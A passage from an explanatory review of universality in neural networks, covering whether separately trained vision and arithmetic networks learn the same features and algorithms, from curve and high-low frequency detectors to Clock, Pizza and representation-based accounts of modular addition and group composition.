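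Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether networks converge on the same axes, meaning the same neurons in a different order. Earlier studies gave some reason to expect this of wide networks. When researchers reordered one network's neurons to match another's and averaged the two sets of weights, the wider the networks were, the less accuracy was lost.

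Brown and colleagues trained versions of a small ResNet up to 32 times the standard width and measured the correlation between two networks' neurons under the best one-to-one pairing. The correlation hardly changed with width. Averaging the two networks' weights worked better in wider networks, but this was also true when they skipped reordering the neurons to match, and even when they averaged a trained network with a random one. Wide networks seem to tolerate noise well enough that the second network's weights do less damage, whether or not its neurons correspond to the first's.

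They also measured a null baseline, which Li and colleagues' percentages lack. Two untrained networks matched each other better than two trained ones did at every width except the narrowest. This may not count against convergent learning, because random filters may mostly respond to crude properties such as brightness and contrast. Those responses would correlate across any two networks, and training may replace them with more specific ones. If so, an average over a whole layer is weak evidence about whether particular learned features recur.

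Individual neurons matter despite the poor matches, and a randomly rotated set of axes works less well than the one training finds. Brown and colleagues randomly rotated a trained layer's values just before the nonlinear function, froze that layer and retrained the later ones. When they did this to successive layers, the network lost about as much accuracy as if those layers had never been trained. Training can still arrive at many different good sets of axes.

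Copying the first two blocks of one network into another and training the rest from a new seed raised the matched correlation considerably. It also made it easier to join the early layers of one network directly to the late layers of the other. Some of the disagreement in later layers therefore probably begins in the early layers.

### Curve detectors

These studies score whole layers without first establishing what any neuron does. Olah and colleagues instead characterised one kind of neuron thoroughly, then looked for it in other networks. They mainly studied InceptionV1, the classifier with the cat-and-car neuron.

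Curve detectors sit in an early layer of InceptionV1 called mixed3b. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, especially if the two sides differ in colour. Each neuron in the family responds to the same curve at a different angle.

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves. The synthetic curves, the pattern of incoming weights and the hand-set replacement weights supply three of them. The others are:

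- When they optimised an image from scratch to activate one of these neurons, the result contained curves. Since everything in such an image is there because it raised the activation, this is causal evidence.
- The ImageNet photographs that activated a neuron most strongly showed curves at the expected angle, and those that activated it moderately showed less perfect or slightly turned ones.
- When they gradually rotated a photograph, one detector fell silent as the next in the family became active. Together the family covers all 360 degrees.
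- Later neurons that take input from the detectors respond to things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals, and combine the detectors in the way one would expect.

Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the seven tests do not rule out a curve detector sometimes responding to something else, and that they did not understand the role of many small incoming weights. But a neuron that mainly detected fur or texture would be unlikely to pass all seven.

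Olah et al. (2020) found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully, including AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also saw a couple of low-level features recur in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes, instead of ImageNet. They called this evidence anecdotal because it was much thinner than their evidence about InceptionV1, and they did not present all seven arguments for each of the other networks. They suspected that universality was probably true but could not say whether low-level visual features were typical or exceptional.

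### High-low frequency detectors

Curves are an obvious feature for an image classifier to detect, and biologists already knew of curve detectors in animals. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a feature few people would have guessed. Fifteen neurons in mixed3a, the layer before the curve detectors, respond when one side of their patch of the image has fine detail (high spatial frequency) and the other is smooth or blurred (low spatial frequency).

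High-low frequency detectors are neurons that respond where fine detail meets a smoother area, which often happens where a sharp object stands against an out-of-focus background. The photographs that most activated one of these neurons included the mesh of a microphone and the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. But the neurons also respond to changes of texture within an object, so they don't only detect object boundaries. Tests with synthetic patterns showed that each neuron responds to a limited range of orientations and that together they cover the full 360 degrees.

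The next layer uses them largely to find boundaries. Of the twenty neurons there with the strongest connections to the family, eight help detect boundaries of some sort. These neurons often respond regardless of which side has the fine detail, which makes sense if they serve only to locate the line between the two sides.

The researchers found similar neurons in three other networks:

| Network | Layer | Depth in the network |
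|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | about 33% |
| AlexNet | Conv2D_2 | about 29% |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | about 33% |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | about 29% |

Depth here is the layer's index divided by the number of layers. The agreement is striking, though AlexNet's is partly luck, since it has so few layers that moving up or down by one would change the figure by more than ten points. The counterparts are individual neurons, not combinations chosen to fit. An AlexNet trained on Places also had some candidates for three orientations.

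So far this shows only that a feature recurs. A neuron with this behaviour could arise in at least two ways. It might combine earlier neurons that already respond to an oriented change in texture. Or it might combine unoriented neurons, with those that detect fine texture on one side and those that detect coarse texture on the other. Both could produce nearly identical activations, so only the weights can distinguish them.

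In InceptionV1 the strongest incoming weights came from two clusters of earlier neurons, and the same two clusters served every detector in the family. To check that the clusters were real, the researchers used a form of non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of weights with a few simple patterns. Write W(c, p, n) for the weight from earlier neuron c, at position p in the patch, to detector n. The factorisation looks for

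W(c, p, n) ≈ H(c) · S₁(p, n) + L(c) · S₂(p, n)

H and L list how much each earlier neuron contributes to the two components, and their values cannot be negative. S₁ and S₂ describe where in the patch each component excites or inhibits the detector, so their values can be positive or negative.

One component responded to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, mostly regardless of orientation. The high-frequency component excited the detector on one side of the patch and inhibited it on the other, and the low-frequency component did the reverse. InceptionV1 thus uses the second construction, with some exceptions. For example, one earlier neuron already had a spatial structure, but its weights suggest it contributes only as a detector of fine texture.

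The researchers repeated the factorisation on AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 and again found one high-frequency and one low-frequency component, arranged with nearly the same symmetry. This is evidence for a recurring circuit, because the networks share the components and the way the weights combine them, as well as the final response. InceptionV1 has a narrow bottleneck before this layer, which might by itself have produced two clean components. Finding them in networks without the bottleneck makes that explanation much less likely.

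A factorisation into two components always returns two components, but it doesn't force one to be high-frequency and the other low-frequency. However, the researchers identified the components in the other networks by looking at optimised images, without a similarity score or a null baseline, and the case covers only one small circuit. It still comes closer than the curve detectors to the standard of evidence that Olah and colleagues had set.

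### A counterpart in the mouse brain

Olah and colleagues had suggested a more ambitious test. If artificial networks predicted a feature that biologists did not know about, and biologists then found it, that would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature.

A possible match has since turned up in mice. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) showed awake mice 5,100 ImageNet photographs while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex. They trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response to any image. For each neuron, they then used the model to generate 20 images that should all activate it strongly but were as different from one another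 as possible. When they showed these images to the same mice, the images produced about 75% of the response to the neuron's single best image, not far below the 85% the model had predicted.

The images showed that many neurons have a receptive field (the area of the scene that affects them) with two parts. One part responds to a piece cut from anywhere in a certain texture, while the other responds only to a fixed pattern. New images built to this description produced 86% of the response to the original 20 images, compared with 31% for images made from a texture alone.

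The two parts also differ in spatial frequency. The texture part responded best to finer detail than the fixed part did in about 77% of the neurons, and the reverse was true in only about 5%. Ding and colleagues then replaced the birds and backgrounds in photographs with striped patterns, and found that the image that would activate a neuron most contained a boundary for 99.1% of the neurons. The two sides of that boundary differed in frequency alone for 39.2% of the neurons, in orientation alone for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. But most simulated neurons of the two classical types responded best to a single uniform pattern.

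Ding and colleagues write that this closely parallels the high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks and may be a feature common to both kinds of visual system. They went further in the abstract of an earlier version, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025), suggesting that "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems". The published abstract does not include this claim.

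The more cautious wording seems right, because the fixed part of a mouse neuron's receptive field requires a particular pattern, whereas the artificial detectors respond to low frequencies more generally. The striped-boundary test was also run only on the predictive model, which is itself a convolutional network and might have introduced some of its own tendencies. The evidence for the two-part structure is stronger, since Ding and colleagues confirmed it in living mice. They also studied the wiring between neurons and found that neurons receiving a connection tended to tolerate more variation than the neurons sending it. But they did not test whether the mouse builds its detectors from separate high- and low-frequency components, so the parallel concerns the feature and not the circuit.

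The study also did not set out to test the prediction. But someone had named this unusual feature as a candidate years earlier, and a search that made few assumptions about what mouse neurons detect found something similar. This is stronger evidence than a resemblance noticed only afterwards, though weaker than the clean confirmation Olah and colleagues had in mind.

### Larger and more varied models

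Finding counterparts by hand is slow, and since 2023 researchers have increasingly automated the search. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) reports individual neurons that represent the same concepts across vision models with different architectures and training tasks. A follow-up, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), gives examples of neurons shared by DiT, which generates images, and OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with captions. The examples come from pairs of models of similar size, the largest with about 4 billion parameters each. Shared neurons are less expected in two models with such different tasks than in two copies of AlexNet. But a method that searches for shared neurons selects for matches, so its examples don't show what fraction of each model's neurons are shared.

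To also catch features that are spread over several neurons, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (*Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025) train one SAE on several vision models at once. The SAE encodes one model's activations and reconstructs the activations of all the models from that code. This training favours features that are useful for more than one model, so the method is better at finding what models have in common than at measuring how much they differ. The shared features they found range from colours and textures to parts and whole objects, so recurrence is not confined to the simple patterns of early layers.

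In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues ask how much computation two large vision models share when both classify a photograph as "rabbit". Their 2026 method, Universal Circuits, learns a common set of features across both models and many layers. For each class, they prune this set to the features that each model's circuit needs, then keep only those that appear in both circuits.

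A few hundred shared features per pair of models were enough to reach 89–98% of the full circuits' accuracy in both models. Hundreds of other features survived pruning in only one model's circuit. These also belonged to the common set, so the models differed in how much they relied on them. The accuracy figure is relative to the full circuits and doesn't measure the percentage of all computation that the models share.

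Some of that difference may come from the way researchers extract circuits. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) compares circuits for image classes in vision transformers. It measures overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. Circuits for two breeds of corgi overlapped much more than circuits for a corgi and a revolver. But circuits for the same class varied from run to run, sharing a core of connections and differing in the rest. Researchers comparing two models need that variation as a baseline, because a feature missing from one model's circuit might appear if they repeated the extraction.

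Thasarathan and colleagues also used the shared features to transfer a class from one model to another without further training the second model. This is a harder test than overlap, because features that were merely active on the same photographs should not have allowed the transfer.

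## Do networks trained on the same small task learn the same algorithm?

Researchers can only compare two image classifiers piece by piece. For networks trained to do arithmetic on a small set of numbers, they have a mathematical list of possible features to check against, and the networks are small enough that they can test every input and account for nearly all of the weights. If separately trained networks ever share an algorithm, it should be easiest to see in these small arithmetic networks.

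### Adding with waves

The most studied task is modular addition, in which a network adds two numbers a and b and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number n. With n = 7, for example, the answer for 3 and 5 is 1, because 8 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 1. The network gives each possible answer c a score, or logit, and outputs the answer with the highest.

Trained networks usually build these scores out of waves. A wave of frequency k contributes

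2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

which reaches its maximum of 2 when c is the right answer. For a = 3, b = 5 and n = 7, the scores are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 1.25 | −0.45 | −1.80 | −1.80 | −0.45 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.45 | 2.00 | −0.45 | −1.80 | 1.25 | 1.25 | −1.80 |
| Both added | 0.80 | 4.00 | 0.80 | −2.25 | −0.55 | −0.55 | −2.25 |

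With frequency 1 alone, the right answer leads its neighbours by only about 0.75. Adding frequency 2 raises the lead to about 3.2, because the answers that came close at frequency 1 do badly at frequency 2.

Any other pair of frequencies would work as well as 1 and 2. For n = 7 there are only three distinct frequencies, since 4, 5 and 6 give the same cosines as 3, 2 and 1. Any one of them gives a lead of 0.75, any two give 3.2, and all three give 7, so seven sets of frequencies would get every sum right. For n = 113, a common choice in this research, there are 56 frequencies and about 3.8 million ways to pick five of them.

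Larger moduli do need several frequencies. For n = 113, a single one gives a lead of just 0.003. But McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved that a few frequencies drawn at random will do. Drop the factor of 2, so that the right answer scores m when there are m frequencies. Then the right answer leads every other by more than δm, with probability at least q, if

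m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2q)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

By this formula, when the modulus n is 113, six frequencies are enough for the right answer to have a 90% chance of leading by more than a tenth of its own score. A modulus ten times larger needs eight frequencies.

ReLU neurons can also compute with any non-zero frequencies. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that, for any odd prime modulus and any choice of these frequencies, a layer of ReLU neurons with random phases gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the layer grows. The task therefore barely restricts which frequencies a network can use.

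### One family of algorithms for seven groups

Modular addition is one case of a more general task, combining two elements of a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into another, where one element changes nothing and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers from 0 to n − 1 form a group under modular addition. The 120 ways of reordering five items form another group, called S5, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. The order matters in S5, unlike in modular addition.

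Mathematicians often study a group by turning its elements into matrices. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), where ab is the combination of a and b. The irreducible representations are the ones that don't split into smaller ones, and every finite group has a finite list of them. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks combine group elements in three steps:

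1. Turn the inputs a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹).

The trace is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when c = ab. For modular addition, the representation with frequency k turns the number a into a rotation by the angle 2πka/n, and the trace in step 3 is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n). The wave method for addition is therefore a special case of this method, and its frequencies correspond to the irreducible representations of the modular addition group.

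Chughtai and colleagues first analyzed one network with 128 hidden neurons, trained on S5. Its scores reflected only two of the six non-trivial representations. The "sign" representation is a single number that records whether a reordering takes an odd or even number of swaps. The "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. Seven neurons worked with the sign representation, 119 worked with the standard one, and 2 never fired.

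The traces of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. When Chughtai and colleagues discarded the rest of the variation, the loss on test inputs fell by 70%, so the rest was slightly harmful noise. When they removed the directions in the hidden layer that carried the standard representation of ab, the loss rose from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is higher than the loss from guessing.

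They then trained networks on seven groups: two of modular addition, two of the symmetries of polygons, two of permutations (S5 and S6) and one containing only the even permutations of five items. For each group they used an MLP and a transformer, with four seeds each. The algorithm fitted all the networks. On average, the representations each network used accounted for at least 93% of the variation in its input and output weights, and 84–96% of the variation in its neurons' activations.

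Networks varied in which representations they used. Over 50 seeds on S5, MLPs most often learned the sign and standard representations. They learned three others less often and never learned one six-dimensional representation. Most runs ended with two representations, but some had more. Transformers consistently learned fewer than MLPs, although they had more parameters. The sign representation came first in training, but the order of the others didn't strictly follow the size of their matrices. In the first network, the sign representation appeared after about 250 passes through the data and the standard one after about 50,000.

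Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to prefer simpler representations, measuring simplicity by size, but size poorly predicted which representations networks learned. S5 has another four-dimensional representation, "standard-sign", which multiplies each standard matrix by the permutation's sign. It would have performed better than the standard representation for weights of the same total size, yet networks learned it less often. From this evidence, they concluded in favor of weak universality and against strong universality.

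How much the choice of frequencies varies also depends on the network's design. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition between frequencies within each neuron, won by the one with the best combination of size and phase in the neuron's random starting weights. Each neuron's frequency is therefore random, but a wide enough layer will include every frequency. The paper's network with 512 neurons covered all 11 frequencies for addition modulo 23. Two such networks would have the same set of frequencies even if no neuron in one had the same frequency as its counterpart in the other.

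McCracken and colleagues found the same full coverage in MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embedding (a table that turns each input number into a vector before the hidden layer). When they added a learned embedding or a second hidden layer, the networks used far fewer frequencies, which the researchers could not explain. So a fairly small design change determines whether networks trained from different random seeds can use different sets of frequencies.

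### Representations or cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on S5 and S6 with the same architecture in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, but reached a different conclusion. They found no matrix multiplication in their networks, apart from the one-dimensional sign representation. Instead, nearly every neuron responded to whether a permutation belonged to certain sets, called cosets.

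One of their neurons is easiest to follow with five cards in a row. The network has to work out the result of shuffle b followed by shuffle a. The neuron adds one number that depends only on a to another that depends only on b:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added if a moves the card in this place to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Added if b moves the card in place 5 to this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

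If b moves the last card to place 2 and a then moves the card in place 2 to the front, the two numbers are −2 and 2, which cancel. The two numbers cancel exactly when the combined shuffle moves the last card to the front. The 24 shuffles that move the card in place 2 to the front all produce the same number, and they form a coset.

Because of its ReLU, one neuron outputs zero when the sum is negative, so a partner neuron with the signs reversed covers those cases. Each fires only when the last card doesn't go to the front, and the output weights then lower the scores of all answers in which it does. There are 25 such facts, one for each pairing of the five starting places with the five destinations, and together they identify any shuffle.

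A coset neuron's inputs must take only a handful of values, which the three-step algorithm does not require of its neurons. Stander and colleagues measured the ratio of how much a neuron's input varied within the cosets of each subgroup to how much it varied overall. In 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 on S6, this ratio was below 1 for more than 99.2% of the neurons, and below one millionth for most of those. Removing the neurons with a ratio of 1 or higher did not change the accuracy of 126 of the 128 S5 networks.

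They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which should help coset neurons because one neuron can then replace two. The average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They point out that the three-step algorithm gives no reason to expect this drop.

Two teams can examine the same kind of network and disagree about what it computes, partly because both accounts lead to the same scores. Suppose a network scores each answer c by counting how many of the five cards c and the correct shuffle ab send to the same place. The right answer agrees on all five, and a wrong one on at most three. The trace of the standard representation for abc⁻¹ is exactly this count minus 1. A network that only counts cosets would therefore match the output of one that multiplies matrices, and correlating the scores with traces can't distinguish them.

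### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found structure that both earlier teams had missed. The standard representation acts on a four-dimensional space, where one can place five evenly spaced vectors so that every matrix in the representation merely shuffles them. Wu and colleagues call such a collection a ρ-set. Each neuron is tied to two of these vectors, u and v, and a third vector p is shared by a whole group of neurons. The neuron receives

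p · (ρ(a⁻¹)u − ρ(b)v)

before the ReLU. This is zero whenever the two shuffled vectors coincide.

The card neuron fits this formula. Its five places correspond to the five vectors, and the vectors' dot products with p are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The part that depends on a is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(a), as Chughtai and colleagues had found, and it takes only five values, one for each coset, as Stander and colleagues had found. Wu and colleagues proved that a function with both properties must have this form.

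Their account also explains why networks learn the standard representation more often than standard-sign. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors in its ρ-set. The smallest ρ-set for the standard representation has 5 vectors and so needs 25 neurons, while the smallest for standard-sign has 10 and needs 100. Ranking the representations by the size of their smallest ρ-set gives the same order as the frequencies Chughtai and colleagues counted over 50 seeds. So some of the apparent arbitrariness between seeds came from using the wrong measure of simplicity.

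Wu and colleagues then tested the explanations by trying to turn them into proofs. If someone really understands a network, they should be able to guarantee its accuracy with less work than running it on all 14,400 pairs of inputs. The program for doing this has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, find a lead that the right answer is sure to have in the idealised network.
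3. Find the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs where the lead is larger than the possible difference.

The real network must get those pairs right, so counting them gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy. A wrong explanation makes the guarantee weaker but never false. The ρ-set explanation saves time in the second step because the idealised network has the same lead on every pair, so checking one pair is enough.

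| Method, on 100 networks trained on S5 | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Try every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | not reported |
| ρ-set explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The 50.4% figure averages two very different outcomes. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half the networks and zero for the other half. It was at least 95% for 45% of all the networks. Many of the networks without a guarantee visibly departed from the explanation. In some, p wasn't the same for all the neurons in a circuit, and in others the circuit lacked neurons for some pairs of vectors.

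A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the coset explanation. The program assumes the worst case for anything an explanation leaves open, and the coset explanation specifies little about the output weights and nothing about the constants added to the scores. Wu and colleagues also couldn't get a useful guarantee from the three-step algorithm, because it doesn't specify how ReLU neurons multiply matrices. All 100 networks had both properties the earlier teams reported, so the failed proofs show only that those properties are not enough to explain the networks' accuracy.

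High guarantees are much stronger evidence, and probably better evidence than interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew could not fit the coset explanation, and the results still went in the same direction as Stander and colleagues' results.

*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) treats this work as unifying the two accounts. That seems right for individual neurons, but Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks as wholes. Their more detailed description explains more about each network it fits, but it fits fewer networks than the looser descriptions, under which all 100 were alike.

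Later theory supports part of this picture. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied networks with one hidden layer and neurons that square their input. They proved that, for any finite group, each neuron almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation (together with its mirror image, where that is different). Within that representation, the weights take the simplest possible form, a matrix of rank one, as in Wu and colleagues' formula. For groups where order doesn't matter, such as modular addition, every non-trivial representation is equally likely. The proof assumes training on the complete table of inputs and uses an approximation to the loss that holds while the scores are small. Within those limits, it shows that networks learn features from a fixed family, but which member each neuron learns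 is random.

### Clock and Pizza

A similar dispute arose over modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and concluded that small changes in design could lead to different algorithms. The two main algorithms the networks learned both start by placing each number a on a circle at the point (cos θₐ, sin θₐ), with θₐ = 2πka/n, where n is the modulus and k is an integer.

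The Clock adds the two angles, as the hour hand does, using identities such as

cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b

This requires multiplying a number that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do that because it multiplies information by weights that themselves depend on the input.

The Pizza takes the point midway between the two points on the circle. The direction of that midpoint, seen from the centre, is halfway between the two angles (or exactly opposite). Doubling its angle therefore gives the sum. No multiplication is needed, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and a pair of ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. Leaving out a factor of 2, the scores are

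Clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

Pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/n)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n)

The extra factor shrinks the correct answer's lead in the Pizza when a and b are far apart on the circle, because their midpoint then lies near the centre. For example, take n = 7 and frequency 1. The sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. In the Clock, the correct answer has the same lead for all three sums. In the Pizza, the factor is 1 for 4 + 4, 0.62 for 3 + 5 and 0.22 for 2 + 6.

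Zhong and colleagues looked for this pattern in two transformers, one with ordinary attention and one with attention weights fixed at a constant. When they isolated one circle at a time in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. They also defined distance irrelevance, a measure that is low when the score of the right answer depends on a − b. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention.

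Next they trained many networks with attention between constant and ordinary. As attention became stronger, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks switched only at stronger attention. Some networks seemed to use both algorithms at once, with one circle for each.

These comparisons leave out most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. They include only those whose main embedding directions were almost perfect waves, which was true of 34.31% of the one-layer transformers and 6–12% of those with two to four layers. This requirement is strict, so some of the excluded networks may have been using impure circles. But in some others, the numbers lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve, so Clock and Pizza don't fully describe what the networks learned.

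### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm. They model this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. One can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately and combining the results.

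For n = 66, a neuron with frequency 11 responds to cos(2π · 11a/66), which equals cos(2πa/6) and so depends only on the remainder when a is divided by 6. The numbers with a given remainder form a coset. For n = 67, which is prime, the numbers can't be split into cosets this way. But the wave with frequency 11 still nearly repeats every six steps, so the neuron responds similarly to numbers that are a few such steps apart. McCracken and colleagues call a set of such numbers an approximate coset. In their algorithm, a network takes a handful of random frequencies, uses each to pick out an approximate coset that contains the answer, and adds up the evidence.

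They tested this on MLPs and transformers with one to four layers under a wide range of training settings. First-layer neurons closely followed the formula

cos(2πfa/n + φ) + cos(2πfb/n + ψ)

where f is the neuron's frequency and φ and ψ are its phases. In many of the networks, replacing the neurons with their fitted waves didn't reduce accuracy. The number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of n, as their theorem suggests. With n = 66, networks favoured frequencies that give exact cosets.

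These results could have come out otherwise, so they are evidence of something shared. The theorem that neurons respond to approximate cosets adds less, because it more or less follows once a neuron follows a wave. A wave is positive over one continuous stretch of its cycle, and nearly any such stretch counts as an approximate coset under the theorem's definition. The substantial finding is that the neurons follow waves with few frequencies. It is less clear that the resemblance to the Chinese Remainder Theorem explains anything further.

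### Discs and tori

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues returned to the dispute in December 2025 with a more specific claim. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues grouped all the first-layer neurons with the same frequency and asked what shape their inputs trace out as a and b vary. The formula for a neuron's input expands to

cos φ cos θₐ − sin φ sin θₐ + cos ψ cos θ_b − sin ψ sin θ_b

so the whole group's inputs depend on just four numbers:

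torus: (cos θₐ, sin θₐ, cos θ_b, sin θ_b)

This is one circle for a and another for b, which together form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. If each neuron has the same phase for both inputs (φ = ψ), the terms pair up and only two numbers matter:

disc: (cos θₐ + cos θ_b, sin θₐ + sin θ_b)

Apart from scale, this is the midpoint from the Pizza algorithm. It is a linear projection of the torus from four dimensions to two, which adds the first coordinate to the third and the second to the fourth.

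For 3 + 5 with n = 7 and frequency 1, the point on the torus is (−0.90, 0.43, −0.22, −0.97) and the point on the disc is (−1.12, −0.54). The point on the disc lies at angle 8π/7. Doubling that angle and subtracting a full turn gives 2π/7, which is the position on the circle of 1, the correct sum mod 7. The projection from the torus to the disc loses very little that addition needs. Swapping a and b gives the same point on the disc, but it also gives the same sum. Otherwise, two pairs share a point on the disc only if each pair consists of opposite points on the circle, which is impossible when n is odd.

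At this stage, a Clock network should show a circle rather than either of these shapes, because its attention layer should already have added the angles. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the trained network that Zhong and colleagues had used as their example of a Clock, and found a disc. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs, as in the Pizza network. The Clock network's activations were also strongest when a and b were close together, which was supposed to identify a Pizza.

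To see whether this was typical, they trained 703 networks of each of four designs. Both kinds of transformer nearly always had matching phases, and so did an MLP that adds the two embeddings before its first layer. An MLP that places the embeddings side by side did not, and its neurons' inputs formed a torus. The result for the adding MLP is unsurprising because its neurons receive only the sum of the embeddings. The result for ordinary attention is more informative because that design could have learned something else.

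They also counted the holes in these shapes for deeper networks, with 100 seeds for each model. A disc has no hole, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and an enclosed space. The transformers and the adding MLP began with discs and moved towards circles in later layers. The side-by-side MLP went straight from torus to circle.

Some differences between the two transformers remained. Under ordinary attention, a few first-layer neurons contained a term that depends directly on the sum a + b, as in a Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues take this to mean that attention works as a weak extra nonlinearity. The two designs also differed clearly on Zhong and colleagues' other measure, which compares how the scores respond to small changes in each of the two embeddings. On a statistical distance between the results for whole groups of networks, the transformers were 0.78 apart, while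 the two MLPs, at opposite extremes, were 1.35 apart. The case against two separate algorithms is therefore strong, but ordinary attention changes how the networks compute the sum.

### What a new description can establish

Whether these networks have learned the same algorithm depends on how closely one describes them:

| Level of description | How far networks that add modulo n agree |
|---|---|
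| Answers | Completely, once trained to full accuracy |
| Type of feature | Waves in nearly all the networks where researchers fitted them |
| Shape of the first layer's inputs | A disc in both kinds of transformer, a torus in the side-by-side MLP |
| How much the scores depend on a − b | Varies by degree with the strength of attention |
| Which frequencies | Differs between seeds, unless the design leads the network to use them all |

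Universality holds near the top of this table and fails near the bottom. Sun and Toneva describe a general trade-off in which interpretations that simplify a network more also fit more networks. A claim that two networks run the same algorithm therefore needs to specify a level of description, preferably one chosen before looking at the results.

Moving to a more abstract description can be legitimate, as with multiplication modulo a prime. Researchers had reported that networks trained on this task use every frequency, with no clear pattern. Replacing numbers with their logarithms turns multiplication into addition, and something similar works for remainders. Modulo 7, the powers of 3, starting from the power 0, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds their exponents, 2 and 3, and looks up the fifth power of 3, which is 5. A regular wave over these exponents looks jumbled when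 the numbers are in their usual order, so *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) uses waves over the exponents to analyse a transformer trained on multiplication. If a few such waves account for the network, the new description has revealed something about it, because random weights would look just as jumbled in the new order.

The ρ-set account passes a similar test. It gives guarantees of accuracy that the older descriptions couldn't, and it explains which representations networks tend to learn. The disc is also a discovery, because the network labelled Clock might not have contained one.

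Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' broadest claim is weaker. They suggest that all their designs compute the same map from the torus to the circle, in different stages:

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (x₁x₃ − x₂x₄, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃)

This map is modular addition written in circular coordinates. Any network that represents its inputs as points on circles and produces the right answer as a point on a circle has to compute it, so all such networks must match at this level.

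The risk is greatest when researchers can choose any translation between a network and an algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, some translation will align any algorithm perfectly with any network. In its experiments, even networks with random, untrained weights aligned almost perfectly with an algorithm. To limit this risk, researchers often allow only linear translations, though *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes disagreement over whether that rule is too loose or too strict.

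The map from torus to disc is linear, so it satisfies the rule, but no linear map can turn the two-dimensional disc back into the torus. If two representations count as the same only when each can be recovered from the other, the side-by-side MLP differs from the transformers. A looser standard that accepts any projection of the torus would also accept a network that sent every input to a single point. The disc is meaningfully related to the torus because it still distinguishes the pairs of numbers that must be told apart to add correctly.

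## Which neurons and features recur in language models?

Researchers have no list of possible features for language models like the one for group operations, so they have to look for matching parts across models, as they do with image classifiers. Between 1% and 5% of individual neurons recur across retrained copies of a model. For SAE features, the share ranges from about 1% to more than 90%, and most of that variation comes from how researchers built and trained the SAEs.

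### Neurons that activate on the same text

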